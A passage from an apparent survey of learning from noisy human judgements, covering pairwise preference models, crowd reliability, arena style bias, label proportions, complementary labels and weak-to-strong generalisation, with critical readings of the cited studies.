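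For the seven-to-three vote, the average loss is 0.693 if the model scores both answers equally, 0.611 if it scores A higher by 0.85, and 0.727 if it scores A higher by 2. In training, each vote moves the gap between the scores towards the answer it favours, in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite result. At a gap of 0.85, the seven votes for A push the gap up by 0.3 each and the three against push it down by 0.7 each, so both totals are 2.1 and the gap stops moving.

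Developers often collect only one vote per pair, so the reward model has to learn what winning answers have in common across thousands of pairs. Voters' random mistakes largely cancel out, but a shared preference for long answers carries over to the reward model's scores and to any model trained on them. The loss doesn't depend on who voted or on whether either answer was correct.

### When comparison beats scoring

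In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers randomly assigned to either compare items or score them. To make the two groups' answers comparable, they converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
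|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photo | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

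Comparing produced fewer errors on six of the seven tasks. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their error figures show how often workers disagreed. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. The times are for the whole task, and the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs, so its workers may have finished sooner partly because they gave fewer answers.

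Comparisons can have fewer errors per judgement than scores and still give a worse result, because a score carries more information. Shah and colleagues therefore combined the answers of five workers at a time on three of the tasks. Comparisons ranked the items more accurately on all three, with rank correlations of 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling mistakes, 0.55 against 0.09 for distances and 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes. For estimating the actual quantities, comparisons had half the squared error of scores on distances and slightly less error on piano notes, while scores were very slightly better on spelling mistakes.

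The 0.09 is surprisingly low if, as in the table, workers' distance scores put four out of five pairs in the right order. An earlier version of the work, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), reported a 46% error rate for those scores, which would fit the 0.09 better. The size of the advantage from comparing on that task is therefore uncertain.

With *n* judgements spread evenly over *d* items, the average squared error per item is σ_c² · d/n for scores, where σ_c is the noise in one score. For comparisons it is σ² · d/n, multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Both errors shrink at the same rate as *n* grows, so buying more judgements doesn't change which method is better. The 2014 paper recommends collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers, measuring the noise and then choosing a method. It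 can't give an exact threshold because its upper and lower bounds on the extra factor are far apart.

Scoring does relatively well when the items differ greatly in quality, because everyone then prefers the same item, and a unanimous vote shows which one is better but not by how much.

### Which pairs to compare

Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and few developers can pay for votes on all of them. The choice of pairs can matter more than their number. The table shows three ways to allocate 4,900 votes among 50 answers of nearly equal quality. In one of these, the chain, judges compare each answer only with the next one.

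| Layout | Pairs | Votes per pair | Typical error in the gap between the first and last answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 49 | 100 | 1.40 |
| Every answer against one reference answer | 49 | 100 | 0.28 |
| All pairs | 1,225 | 4 | 0.20 |

When the vote is close to even, a gap estimated from *m* votes has a variance of about 4/*m*, or 0.04 for 100 votes. The chain connects the first and last answers through 49 such gaps, so the variances add up to 1.96, which gives a standard error of 1.40. With a reference answer, only two gaps separate those two answers. When judges compare all pairs, the four direct votes on a pair are weak evidence, but 48 indirect comparisons through a third answer add to it.

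Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error grows with the square of the number of items in the last two layouts, and at least with its cube in a chain. They also tried five layouts with 140 online workers per task. Comparing all pairs did best overall and the chain did worst. If each answer is compared with only a few others from across the whole set, the error grows at the same rate as when all pairs are compared. If two groups of answers are never compared, directly or through other answers, the votes can't show which group is better.

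### Estimating the judges' reliability too

The standard Bradley-Terry fit counts every judge equally. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended it with a method called Crowd-BT, which gives each judge *k* a reliability η_k, the probability that the judge agrees with the true preference. The probability that this judge prefers A becomes

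P = η_k · p + (1 − η_k) · (1 − p)

where *p* is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. With η_k = 1 this is the original model. A judge with η_k = 0.5 is guessing, so P is always 0.5 and the vote has no effect on the scores. At η_k = 0, every vote counts in reverse.

Crowd-BT estimates the reliabilities and the scores in turn, much as Dawid-Skene alternates between judges and labels:

1. Assume that every judge is perfectly reliable and fit the scores.
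2. Hold the scores fixed and find the reliability that best explains each judge's votes.
3. Fit the scores again with those reliabilities, and repeat until nothing changes.

Each answer also gets one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent, so that answers that win every comparison don't get infinite scores.

In a simulation with 100 items and 100 judges, Chen and colleagues measured how many pairs each method put in the right order.

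| Judges' average reliability | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT, starting from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |

In the third row, the crowd contains both good judges and judges who are usually wrong, and Crowd-BT can use both. In the last row, most judges are wrong more often than right, and the method reverses the ranking. This can happen because reversing all the scores and replacing each η_k with 1 − η_k leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so the votes alone aren't enough to tell which version is true. Testing each judge on five pairs with known answers was enough to identify the right version.

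The gain was smaller on real data. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two passages was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents with known reading levels. Bradley-Terry put 68.2% of all document pairs in the right order and Crowd-BT 69.8%. The judges were already fairly reliable, so Crowd-BT had little to correct. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores reduced accuracy to 66.9%, perhaps because it treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous vote.

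A version of Crowd-BT also chooses which judge sees which pair next, based on how much the answer is likely to change the estimates. Chen and colleagues report that it reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the votes, or about 380. The best accuracy was 69.8%, so 90% of it is only about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Crowd-BT assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every pair. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) relaxes this assumption by letting the chance of a reversed preference depend on the pair. Errors that judges share mislead Crowd-BT, as they do Dawid-Skene, so judges who all prefer the longer answer will look reliable.

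### How well experts agree when they compare

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting. The experts scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on composition, colour and three other qualities, and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's *W* (0 when rankings are unrelated, 1 when they are identical), averaged 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for rankings based on scores. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

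Comparisons kept their advantage over scores when the researchers equalised the number of judgements, so the larger number of comparisons (45,900, against 3,750 scores) does not fully explain it. The study used half of all possible pairs. A separate test suggested that this was plenty, because rankings from half the pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with rankings from all of them.

Scores were still useful for setting the scale. The researchers anchored it with paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on, so that a fitted score of 4 meant roughly what the experts meant by a 4. Two ways of turning comparisons into scores then gave nearly identical results, differing by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the anchors.

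Experts agree much less about AI safety research proposals. For the TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals written by an AI model, and derived the comparisons from the scores. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers in different pairs, who had not discussed the proposals with each other, preferred the same one.

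| | Any confidence | Strong confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

The headline rise in agreement from 53% to 68% reflects both discussion and a filter that keeps only judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence. Across all judgements, discussion didn't raise agreement. It may have helped among the confident ones, where agreement was 59% without discussion and 68% with it, but these figures come from 76 and 65 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

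The benchmark includes only clear cases, 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would be 77% accurate on these clear cases, where accuracy is how often other researchers' scores would favour the same proposal. They could check this on 50 of these pairs, each with one researcher who had scored both proposals, and found 83% agreement.

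The recorded discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. More careful reading would not settle the 23% in which the researchers had different expectations about how well a technique would work, or the 21% in which they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

Both studies used expert judges. The painting result probably applies in part to non-experts, since they can also differ in how they use a scale, and Shah and colleagues found a similar advantage among online workers. It is less clear that confidence filtering would work with non-experts, because judges must know when they are right. Bowman and colleagues' participants were sometimes wrong even when their combined confidence was at the maximum. Both expert studies also measured agreement without a ground truth, and people who know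 little about a subject can agree for bad reasons.

### Two wrong answers and circular preferences

Judges comparing two answers must rank one above the other unless they are allowed to reject both. If four attempted proofs are all wrong, the judges' votes will still rank one of them first, probably the most convincing. A reward model trained on these votes will give that proof the highest score, and the score won't show that the proof is wrong. Comparing two sets of answers instead of two single answers has the same problem.

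Developers can add some of the missing information by including an answer of known quality among the items, using scored anchors as in the painting study, or letting judges say that neither answer is acceptable. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, has a "both are bad" button for this. However, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes cast over time on model versions that stayed fixed to argue that people's standards have risen. If so, an answer that was acceptable one year might get a "both are bad" vote the next.

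A group's preferences can also be circular, even when each judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no favourite. Bradley-Terry gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although each actual vote was two to one. Comparing the predicted votes with the real ones can reveal such cases, which a ranking alone does not show.

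### Style and correctness in chatbot arenas

Chatbot Arena collects comparisons on a large scale from visitors it does not select for expertise. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It uses the votes to rank the models on a public leaderboard.

Visitors choose their own prompts, so they may know enough to judge some answers but not others, but they can always see how long an answer is and how it looks. *RSI Arena* (2026) ran a similar test with ten models, in which the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Lists and bold text were also associated with winning.

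A preference for longer answers might be harmless if longer answers are usually better, but it is dangerous when judges have no other basis for choosing. Suppose judges who can't follow either of two proofs choose the longer one 72% of the time. When the longer proof is wrong, each judge has a 28% chance of being right. Even if their choices are independent, a majority of eleven such judges will pick the correct proof only about 6% of the time.

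Arena operators try to separate style from quality by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (s_A − s_B) + γ · (length_A − length_B)

Here γ is the effect of length, which the fit estimates together with the scores. Bold text, lists and other features get their own terms. In *RSI Arena*, this adjustment narrowed the spread between the best and worst models from 365 to 208 rating points, so a large part of the original spread was associated with style.

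It is harder to say whether that part was bias. If style had merely misled voters, removing its effect should have brought the ranking closer to the models' benchmark results, but the correlation was 0.73 before the adjustment and 0.72 after it. With only ten models, this is weak evidence either way. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that an earlier adjustment of this kind on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, changed the ranking without settling whether style was a bias or a sign of better answers. The paper's own analysis covers about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models, collected by Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning after adjustment for other features, though a varied vocabulary could easily reflect a better answer.

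The evidence that arena votes match expert judgement is indirect. In *RSI Arena*, models' ratings from human votes correlated at 0.77 with their scores on GPQA, whose answer key comes from experts, and at 0.95 with their scores on WildBench, where an AI judge rates chat answers. Correlations across models don't show how often voters pick the correct answer to a particular question. A stronger model may give more accurate and better written answers, and voters could rank it first for the writing alone. A direct test would have experts judge the same pairs of answers as the public.

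Researchers can isolate the effect of style by changing an answer's presentation but not its content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with 30 pairs of answers, each with one version in headings and lists and one in plain prose. The human annotators agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which suggests they had no strong shared preference. Four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version more often than the people did. The sample is small, but if the result holds, replacing human judges with AI models could introduce a shared error in favor of formatting, where people's choices vary with individual taste.

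Reward models can exaggerate such preferences too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) made answers longer, vaguer, more flattering, more structured or more jargon-heavy, and compared people's preferences with those of reward models. The two differed most on vagueness and jargon, by more than 50%, and least on structure, by about 15%.

The design of the task may reduce the influence of length. In *SocialArena* (2026), people compared short role-playing replies using detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The longer reply won only 51% of the time. But the two replies typically differed by only three tokens (words or parts of words), so length had little chance to influence the judges, and the result doesn't show whether this design would work for long answers. Judges also chose the second reply slightly more often than the first, by 44% to 39%. Showing each pair in both orders to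 different judges would cancel that preference.

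## Learning from labels on sets and from ruled-out answers

People who can't say which answer is right, or even which of two is better, may still be able to give other useful labels. A *set-level label* describes a set of items as a whole. For example, a manager may know that programmers later undid about a third of the last 30 AI-written code changes, or that a program stopped working after ten changes went in together. A *complementary label* names a wrong answer, as when a cardiologist is sure that a patient does not have heart disease but doesn't know what the illness is.

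### From a label on a set to its items

*Learning from Aggregate Observations* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives a general method for training on set-level labels. The model takes one item at a time and outputs a probability for each value the item could have, such as "correct" or "wrong". Training then adjusts the model to make the observed set-level labels as likely as possible.

Suppose a model estimates that three answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being correct, and someone reports that exactly two are correct. Three combinations of correct answers fit the report.

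| Correct answers | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.018 |

The probabilities add up to 0.504, which is the model's probability for the report. Answer 1 is correct in the first two rows, so its probability of being correct given the report is 0.486/0.504, or 0.96. The same calculation gives 0.79 for answer 2 and 0.25 for answer 3. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards these values.

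In general, for a set of *m* items,

P(label | x₁, …, x_m) = Σ P(z₁ | x₁) · … · P(z_m | x_m)

where x is an item, z is its hidden value, and the sum covers every combination of values that would produce the label. The formula assumes that the label depends only on the hidden values, and that these are independent once the items are known. Zhang and colleagues warn that the second assumption may fail when the items in a set resemble each other, as ten answers from the same model might.

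When the label is a share or a count, as in this example, researchers call the problem *learning from label proportions*. In *multiple-instance learning*, the label only records whether the set contains at least one item of a certain kind, which *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) describes as a logical OR. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.838. A report that none is wrong settles all three, but a report that at least one is wrong only raises the probability of an error from 0.70 to 0.84 for answer 3 and from 0.10 to 0.12 for answer 1.

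Multiple-instance learning began with predicting which molecules would work as drugs. A molecule can take several shapes, and chemists may know that it works without knowing which shape is responsible. Angelidis and Lapata (2017) applied the idea to text in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*. Their model learned from labels on whole documents to classify individual sentences as positive or negative.

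People rarely know the exact share of each label in a set, but rough limits can be enough. Hope and Shahaf (2016), in *Ballpark Learning*, grouped film reviews by whether they contained the word "great", "good" or "bad". About 60%, 45% and 25% of the reviews in these groups were positive. The learner received only the order of the groups by share of positive reviews and loose limits on those shares. It alternated between guessing labels that fit the limits and training a classifier on those guesses. It classified 71% of reviews correctly, as many as a standard classifier trained on 100 individually labelled reviews.

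Hope and Shahaf also predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, using rough income shares for four levels of education. Their method was 74% accurate, compared with 71% for a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled people. But the group sizes and shares they report imply that about three-quarters of the people earned less than $50,000, so a program that always gave that answer would be about 75% accurate.

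### Why differences leave the level open

Some labels on sets can't determine the values of the individual items, however many labels a developer collects. Suppose judges can tell how many points apart two essays are but not what score either deserves. They report that essay A is two points better than B, and that B is three points better than C. Scores of 7, 5 and 2 fit both reports, and so do 57, 55 and 52.

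To see that this holds in general, take two predictors, f and g, that both match every observed difference:

f(x₁) − f(x₂) = g(x₁) − g(x₂)

Moving the terms around gives

f(x₁) − g(x₁) = f(x₂) − g(x₂)

The predictors f and g therefore differ by the same constant on every item. The differences between essays' scores don't determine this constant, but one essay with a known score does. If C scores 4, then B scores 7 and A scores 9.

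Zhang and colleagues prove that the same is true when judges report only which of two items has the higher value, provided that the noise in those values has a fixed size. A developer can then infer the gap between A and B from how often A beats B, as in the Bradley-Terry model. However, the gaps are measured in units of the assumed noise, so a developer who assumes twice as much noise will get gaps twice as large.

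The report "this batch is better than that one" has the same limitation, since it doesn't fix the level. An average or a share does, but it also passes on the judge's bias. If a judge overestimates the share of correct answers by ten percentage points in every set, the trained predictor will overestimate it by the same amount. That bias cancels when two batches are compared, because it is the same for both.

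### What larger sets lose

A larger set leaves more possibilities for which items are wrong. If half are wrong, there are two possibilities in a set of two, 70 in a set of eight and 12,870 in a set of 16.

Large random sets also have similar shares of wrong answers. If a third of all answers are wrong, the share in a random set of nine typically differs from a third by about 16 percentage points. In a set of 100 it differs by about five, which is probably less than the error in most people's estimates. A developer could make the shares differ more by grouping answers by topic, but then a model could match every label by learning that geometry answers are often wrong, without learning to recognise a wrong answer. *On Learning from Label Proportions* proves that a model that predicts the shares well also predicts the individual items well, but only under certain conditions.

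Zhang and colleagues tested their method on tables of numerical data, labelling each set of four items with the average of their values. The figures below are squared errors for a predictor built from many small decision trees. The second column shows the errors when the researchers used that average as the label for each item in the set.

| Quantity predicted | Average copied to each item | Average, Zhang and colleagues' method | Only the order of pairs | Individual labels |
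|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of shellfish | 7.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Noise from a wing section | 28.7 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Fuel economy of cars | 36.3 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Strength of concrete | 172.4 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 24.8 |
| House prices | 52.2 | 14.9 | 23.5 | 13.1 |
| Output of a power plant | 170.1 | 12.8 | 26.1 | 11.8 |

On most of the datasets, the method did almost as well as learning from individual labels. The results for order slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers ignored any constant shift and used ten times as many pairs as items.

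Zhang and colleagues also varied the set size from two to 16 and call the loss in accuracy marginal. It was marginal for the decision trees, whose error on fuel economy rose from 10.0 to 10.7, but larger for a simple linear predictor, whose error on the same data rose from 13.5 to 21.5. The main experiment used as many sets as training items. If the researchers kept to this when they varied the set size, each item appeared in about 16 sets when the sets held 16 items. Labelling those sets would mean reading eight times as much as labelling the same number of pairs, so the comparison leaves out most of the work that large sets require.

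None of these studies asked people to judge sets of language-model outputs. Zhang and colleagues calculated every set-level label from known values, and Hope and Shahaf derived their loose limits from the true shares. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (2025) uses sets of items generated by a language model, but each set's label describes the text that the model analysed, not whether the model's outputs were right. So it is unclear whether someone who can't tell which of 30 proofs are wrong could estimate that about ten are. Records, such as how many code changes programmers undid, seem a more promising source of set-level labels than people's impressions.

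### Measuring accuracy from ruled-out answers

Complementary labels suit questions that span several fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses them to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that no single person could answer. Each option has its own specialist. On a question about a diagnosis, a cardiologist might be responsible for the heart disease option and an oncologist for the cancer option. Each judge is an expert in one field but a non-expert on the question as a whole.

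1. For each question, pick one of the options at random.
2. Ask the specialist for that option whether it is the answer.
3. If the specialist confirms it, save it as an *ordinary label*, which names the right answer. If the specialist rules it out, save it as a complementary label.
4. Compare the model's answers with both kinds of label.

Let K be the number of options, A the model's true accuracy, and q the share of its predictions that avoid the ruled-out option. When the model is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, so the model avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Together,

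q = A + (1 − A) · (K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a true accuracy of 80%, q is 2.8/3, or 93.3%. A model that guesses at random has a q of 75%, which the formula correctly converts to 25%.

Multiplying q by K − 1 also multiplies its random error. The variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n for *n* complementary labels, compared with A(1 − A)/n for *n* ordinary ones. Dividing the first by the second shows how many complementary labels it takes to match one ordinary label:

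1 + (K − 2)/A

In the example this is 1 + 2/0.8, or 3.5. If a developer sends out 1,000 four-option questions, specialists will confirm about 250 options and rule out about 750. The 750 complementary labels are equivalent to about 214 ordinary ones (750/3.5), so the 1,000 yes-or-no judgements provide as much information as about 464 full answers.

### Finance, medicine and agent design

Yin and colleagues generated all their complementary labels from answer keys, so their experiments test the mathematics but not how well specialists would provide such labels. On MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an estimated accuracy of 92.7% for a small OpenAI model, the same as the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions, the estimate averaged 77.0%, compared with 78.0% from the full key. But it had a standard deviation of 12.5 points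 across three runs, so a developer relying on one run could easily have been misled.

For finance, they had a model sort Japanese company reports into 16 industries, as if each industry had its own analyst. For medicine, they found no public benchmark with one specialty per answer, so they used research abstracts sorted by disease type. The table gives the estimated accuracy and its average standard deviation within a run.

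| Labels used | 496 company reports | 3,269 company reports | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 70.4% ± 1.0 |
| Complementary only | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 68.8% ± 1.1 |
| Both, weighted by precision | 18.0% ± 6.5 | 22.6% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

Combining both kinds of label gave the most precise estimate on all three datasets, but the gain was small for the company reports. With 16 options, specialists would confirm an industry for about 31 of the 496 reports and rule one out for the other 465. When the model's accuracy is about 20%, it takes 71 complementary labels to match one ordinary label, so the 465 are equivalent to only six or seven ordinary labels. The method therefore helps least when there are many fields and the model is often wrong, which may well be true of hard interdisciplinary questions.

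Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to improve workflows, which are ways to arrange several calls to a language model, such as having it draft several answers and then choose one. The programs ADAS and AFlow search for good workflows, normally by scoring each candidate against known answers. Here they instead used either q or the accuracy calculated from it, on 88 to 120 validation questions. The table shows the accuracy of the workflows they found.

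| Search program and score | GPQA | Mathematics | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS, q | 47.2% | 88.1% | 61.6% |
| ADAS, converted to accuracy | 42.4% | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| AFlow, q | 47.2% | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| AFlow, converted to accuracy | 47.2% | 86.8% | 68.9% |

Yin and colleagues report that both programs beat seven kinds of hand-designed workflow on all three benchmarks. They attribute the differences between the two scores to the converted score's larger variance. But accuracy rises linearly with q, so on the same labels both scores rank any two workflows identically. The gaps of up to 6.2 points must come from chance or from how the search programs use the size of a score. Since Yin and colleagues reported the better version each time, they may have overstated the advantage over hand-designed workflows. The search also left the language model unchanged, so the experiment does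 not show what a model would learn from training on complementary labels.

### When the estimate goes wrong

The formula assumes random routing, but a hospital would more naturally send a case to the department that seems most likely to be responsible. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on four-option questions and its mistakes always fall on the most tempting wrong option. If the specialist for that option judges every question, q is 80% and the formula gives an accuracy of 40%. If the specialists only rule out absurd options that the model never chooses, q and the estimated accuracy are both 100%.

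Letting judges choose what to rule out causes a similar problem. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed online workers a photo with four randomly chosen labels and asked them to pick any label that was wrong. Workers favoured certain labels, often ruling out "airplane" or "automobile" when the photo showed an animal. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) describes this imbalance as fairly mild compared with the imbalance in labels produced by models. Still, in the digit-recognition tests in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017), a training method that assumed wrong labels were chosen evenly lost accuracy when they were not. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by having the researchers pick the option.

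Each question must also have exactly one correct option. If none of four options is correct, every specialist will rule theirs out, and the model's answer will avoid the ruled-out option 75% of the time. The formula then gives 25% accuracy for a model that is always wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open-ended problems into multiple-choice ones, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether their part caused a bug. That would fail for a bug caused by two parts interacting, since every engineer could truthfully say their part works as intended.

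Finally, specialists have to be right when they rule out an option. Suppose they wrongly reject the correct option 10% of the time but never confirm a wrong one. Of 1,000 four-option questions, 250 go to the specialist for the correct option, who rejects it in 25 cases. This gives 775 complementary labels, 25 of which rule out the right answer. A model with 80% accuracy avoids the ruled-out option on 700 of the other 750 questions, but on only five of these 25, so q is 91.0% and the estimated accuracy is 73%. The 225 confirmed answers would still give an estimate of about 80%, so a gap between the two estimates can be a sign of wrong rejections. With this many questions, though, chance alone typically produces a gap of about four points.

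The damage grows with the number of options. Wang and colleagues found that 3.9% of the labels their workers ruled out on a ten-option task were correct. At that error rate, the formula would give an accuracy of about 52% for a model that is 80% accurate. These workers earned three cents per ten photos, so specialists may well be more careful, but they would also face much harder questions than recognising an animal.

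Wang and colleagues also trained image classifiers on the workers' labels, which reached at most 38% accuracy. Classifiers trained on computer-generated complementary labels, which had no errors and were drawn evenly from the wrong answers, reached at most 64%. Those trained on ordinary labels for the same ten categories reached 83%. Accuracy rose towards the error-free level as the researchers removed the workers' incorrect labels, so errors accounted for most of the gap between 38% and 64%. The researchers had first planned to use 100 categories, but none of the training methods they tried produced a useful classifier for that many, even from error-free complementary labels.

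## Training a stronger model on weak labels

Wrong labels made the image classifiers in Wang and colleagues' experiment much less accurate, but a model can be more reliable than its labels. A large language model learns a great deal from text before it is *fine-tuned*, or trained further on a particular task, so poor labels may be enough to show it which task to do. If so, a model trained on a non-expert panel's labels could be right more often than the panel. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

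### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small language models in place of human judges:

1. Fine-tune a small model on ground truth. This is the *weak supervisor*.
2. Use it to label new examples. Some of these weak labels will be wrong.
3. Fine-tune a larger model, the *strong student*, on the weak labels alone.
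4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the weak labels worked as well as ground truth.

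PGR depends on the supervisor's accuracy as well as the student's. If the supervisor in this example were 50% accurate and the student still reached 72%, the PGR would rise to 73%. When the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling, a one-point change in the student's accuracy can change the PGR substantially.

### Results for language tasks, chess and reward models

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between tasks.

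The *language tasks* came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions. Even very weak supervisors gave a PGR above 20%, and the largest students often exceeded 50%. Burns and colleagues then changed the training loss so that it also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers. In simplified form, the new loss is

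(1 − γ) · (loss against the weak label) + γ · (loss against the student's own answer)

where γ rises from zero during training. Suppose the student thinks an answer is correct and γ is 0.3. If the supervisor gives "correct" a 40% chance, the loss is lowest when the student gives it 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%, so the student keeps its answer. If the supervisor gives it only 5%, the loss is lowest at about 34%, and the student switches. The student can therefore overrule a hesitant supervisor but not a confident one. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, perhaps because it also reinforces a student's own mistakes.

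In the *chess* puzzles, the student had to find the best move. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, the PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the pattern in the language tasks. Burns and colleagues got better results when the supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labelled puzzles for the next one, and so on up to the largest. This method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

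*Reward modelling* was the weakest case and the one closest to how developers use human judgements. A small reward model compared pairs of ChatGPT answers, and a larger one learned from its choices. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. It rose by about 10 to 20 points when the researchers first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without any preferences. Also stopping training at the best moment would have raised it to 30–40%, but finding that moment requires ground truth. The "ground truth" in this task was a set of human preferences, so even a PGR of 100% would only mean that the student predicts people's preferences as well as a model trained on them directly. Burns and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy but didn't train a main model to earn high scores from it.

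They left open why reward modelling did so much worse than the language tasks. Some of the later experiments described below come close to the ceiling on multiple-choice questions and chess, and one trains a reward model for steps of reasoning. None repeats the test on ChatGPT preferences.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A supervisor's labels reflect the task, which the student can easily learn, but they also contain mistakes that may follow no pattern the student can use. If the mistakes are effectively noise to the student, it will learn the task without reproducing many of them.

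Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although the training pushed all of them to copy the labels. But the students still copied many mistakes, and in many cases they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is 60% accurate and the student gives the same answer 75% of the time, at least 15% of the student's answers repeat a mistake.

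The student copies the supervisor's labels more closely as training continues. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR. With unlimited data and ordinary training, a flexible enough student would reproduce the labels perfectly, so its PGR would be zero. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from mathematical bounds on the student's error and recommends against training for too long.

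A student may also hold more information about the right answer than its answers show. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used ground-truth labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the larger model's internal activity. The classifier was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore made the correct answers easier to extract, even though many of those labels were wrong.

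### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculate how much a student gains by failing to copy its supervisor. They call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels the *misfit*. Under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where both errors are average squared distances from the truth.

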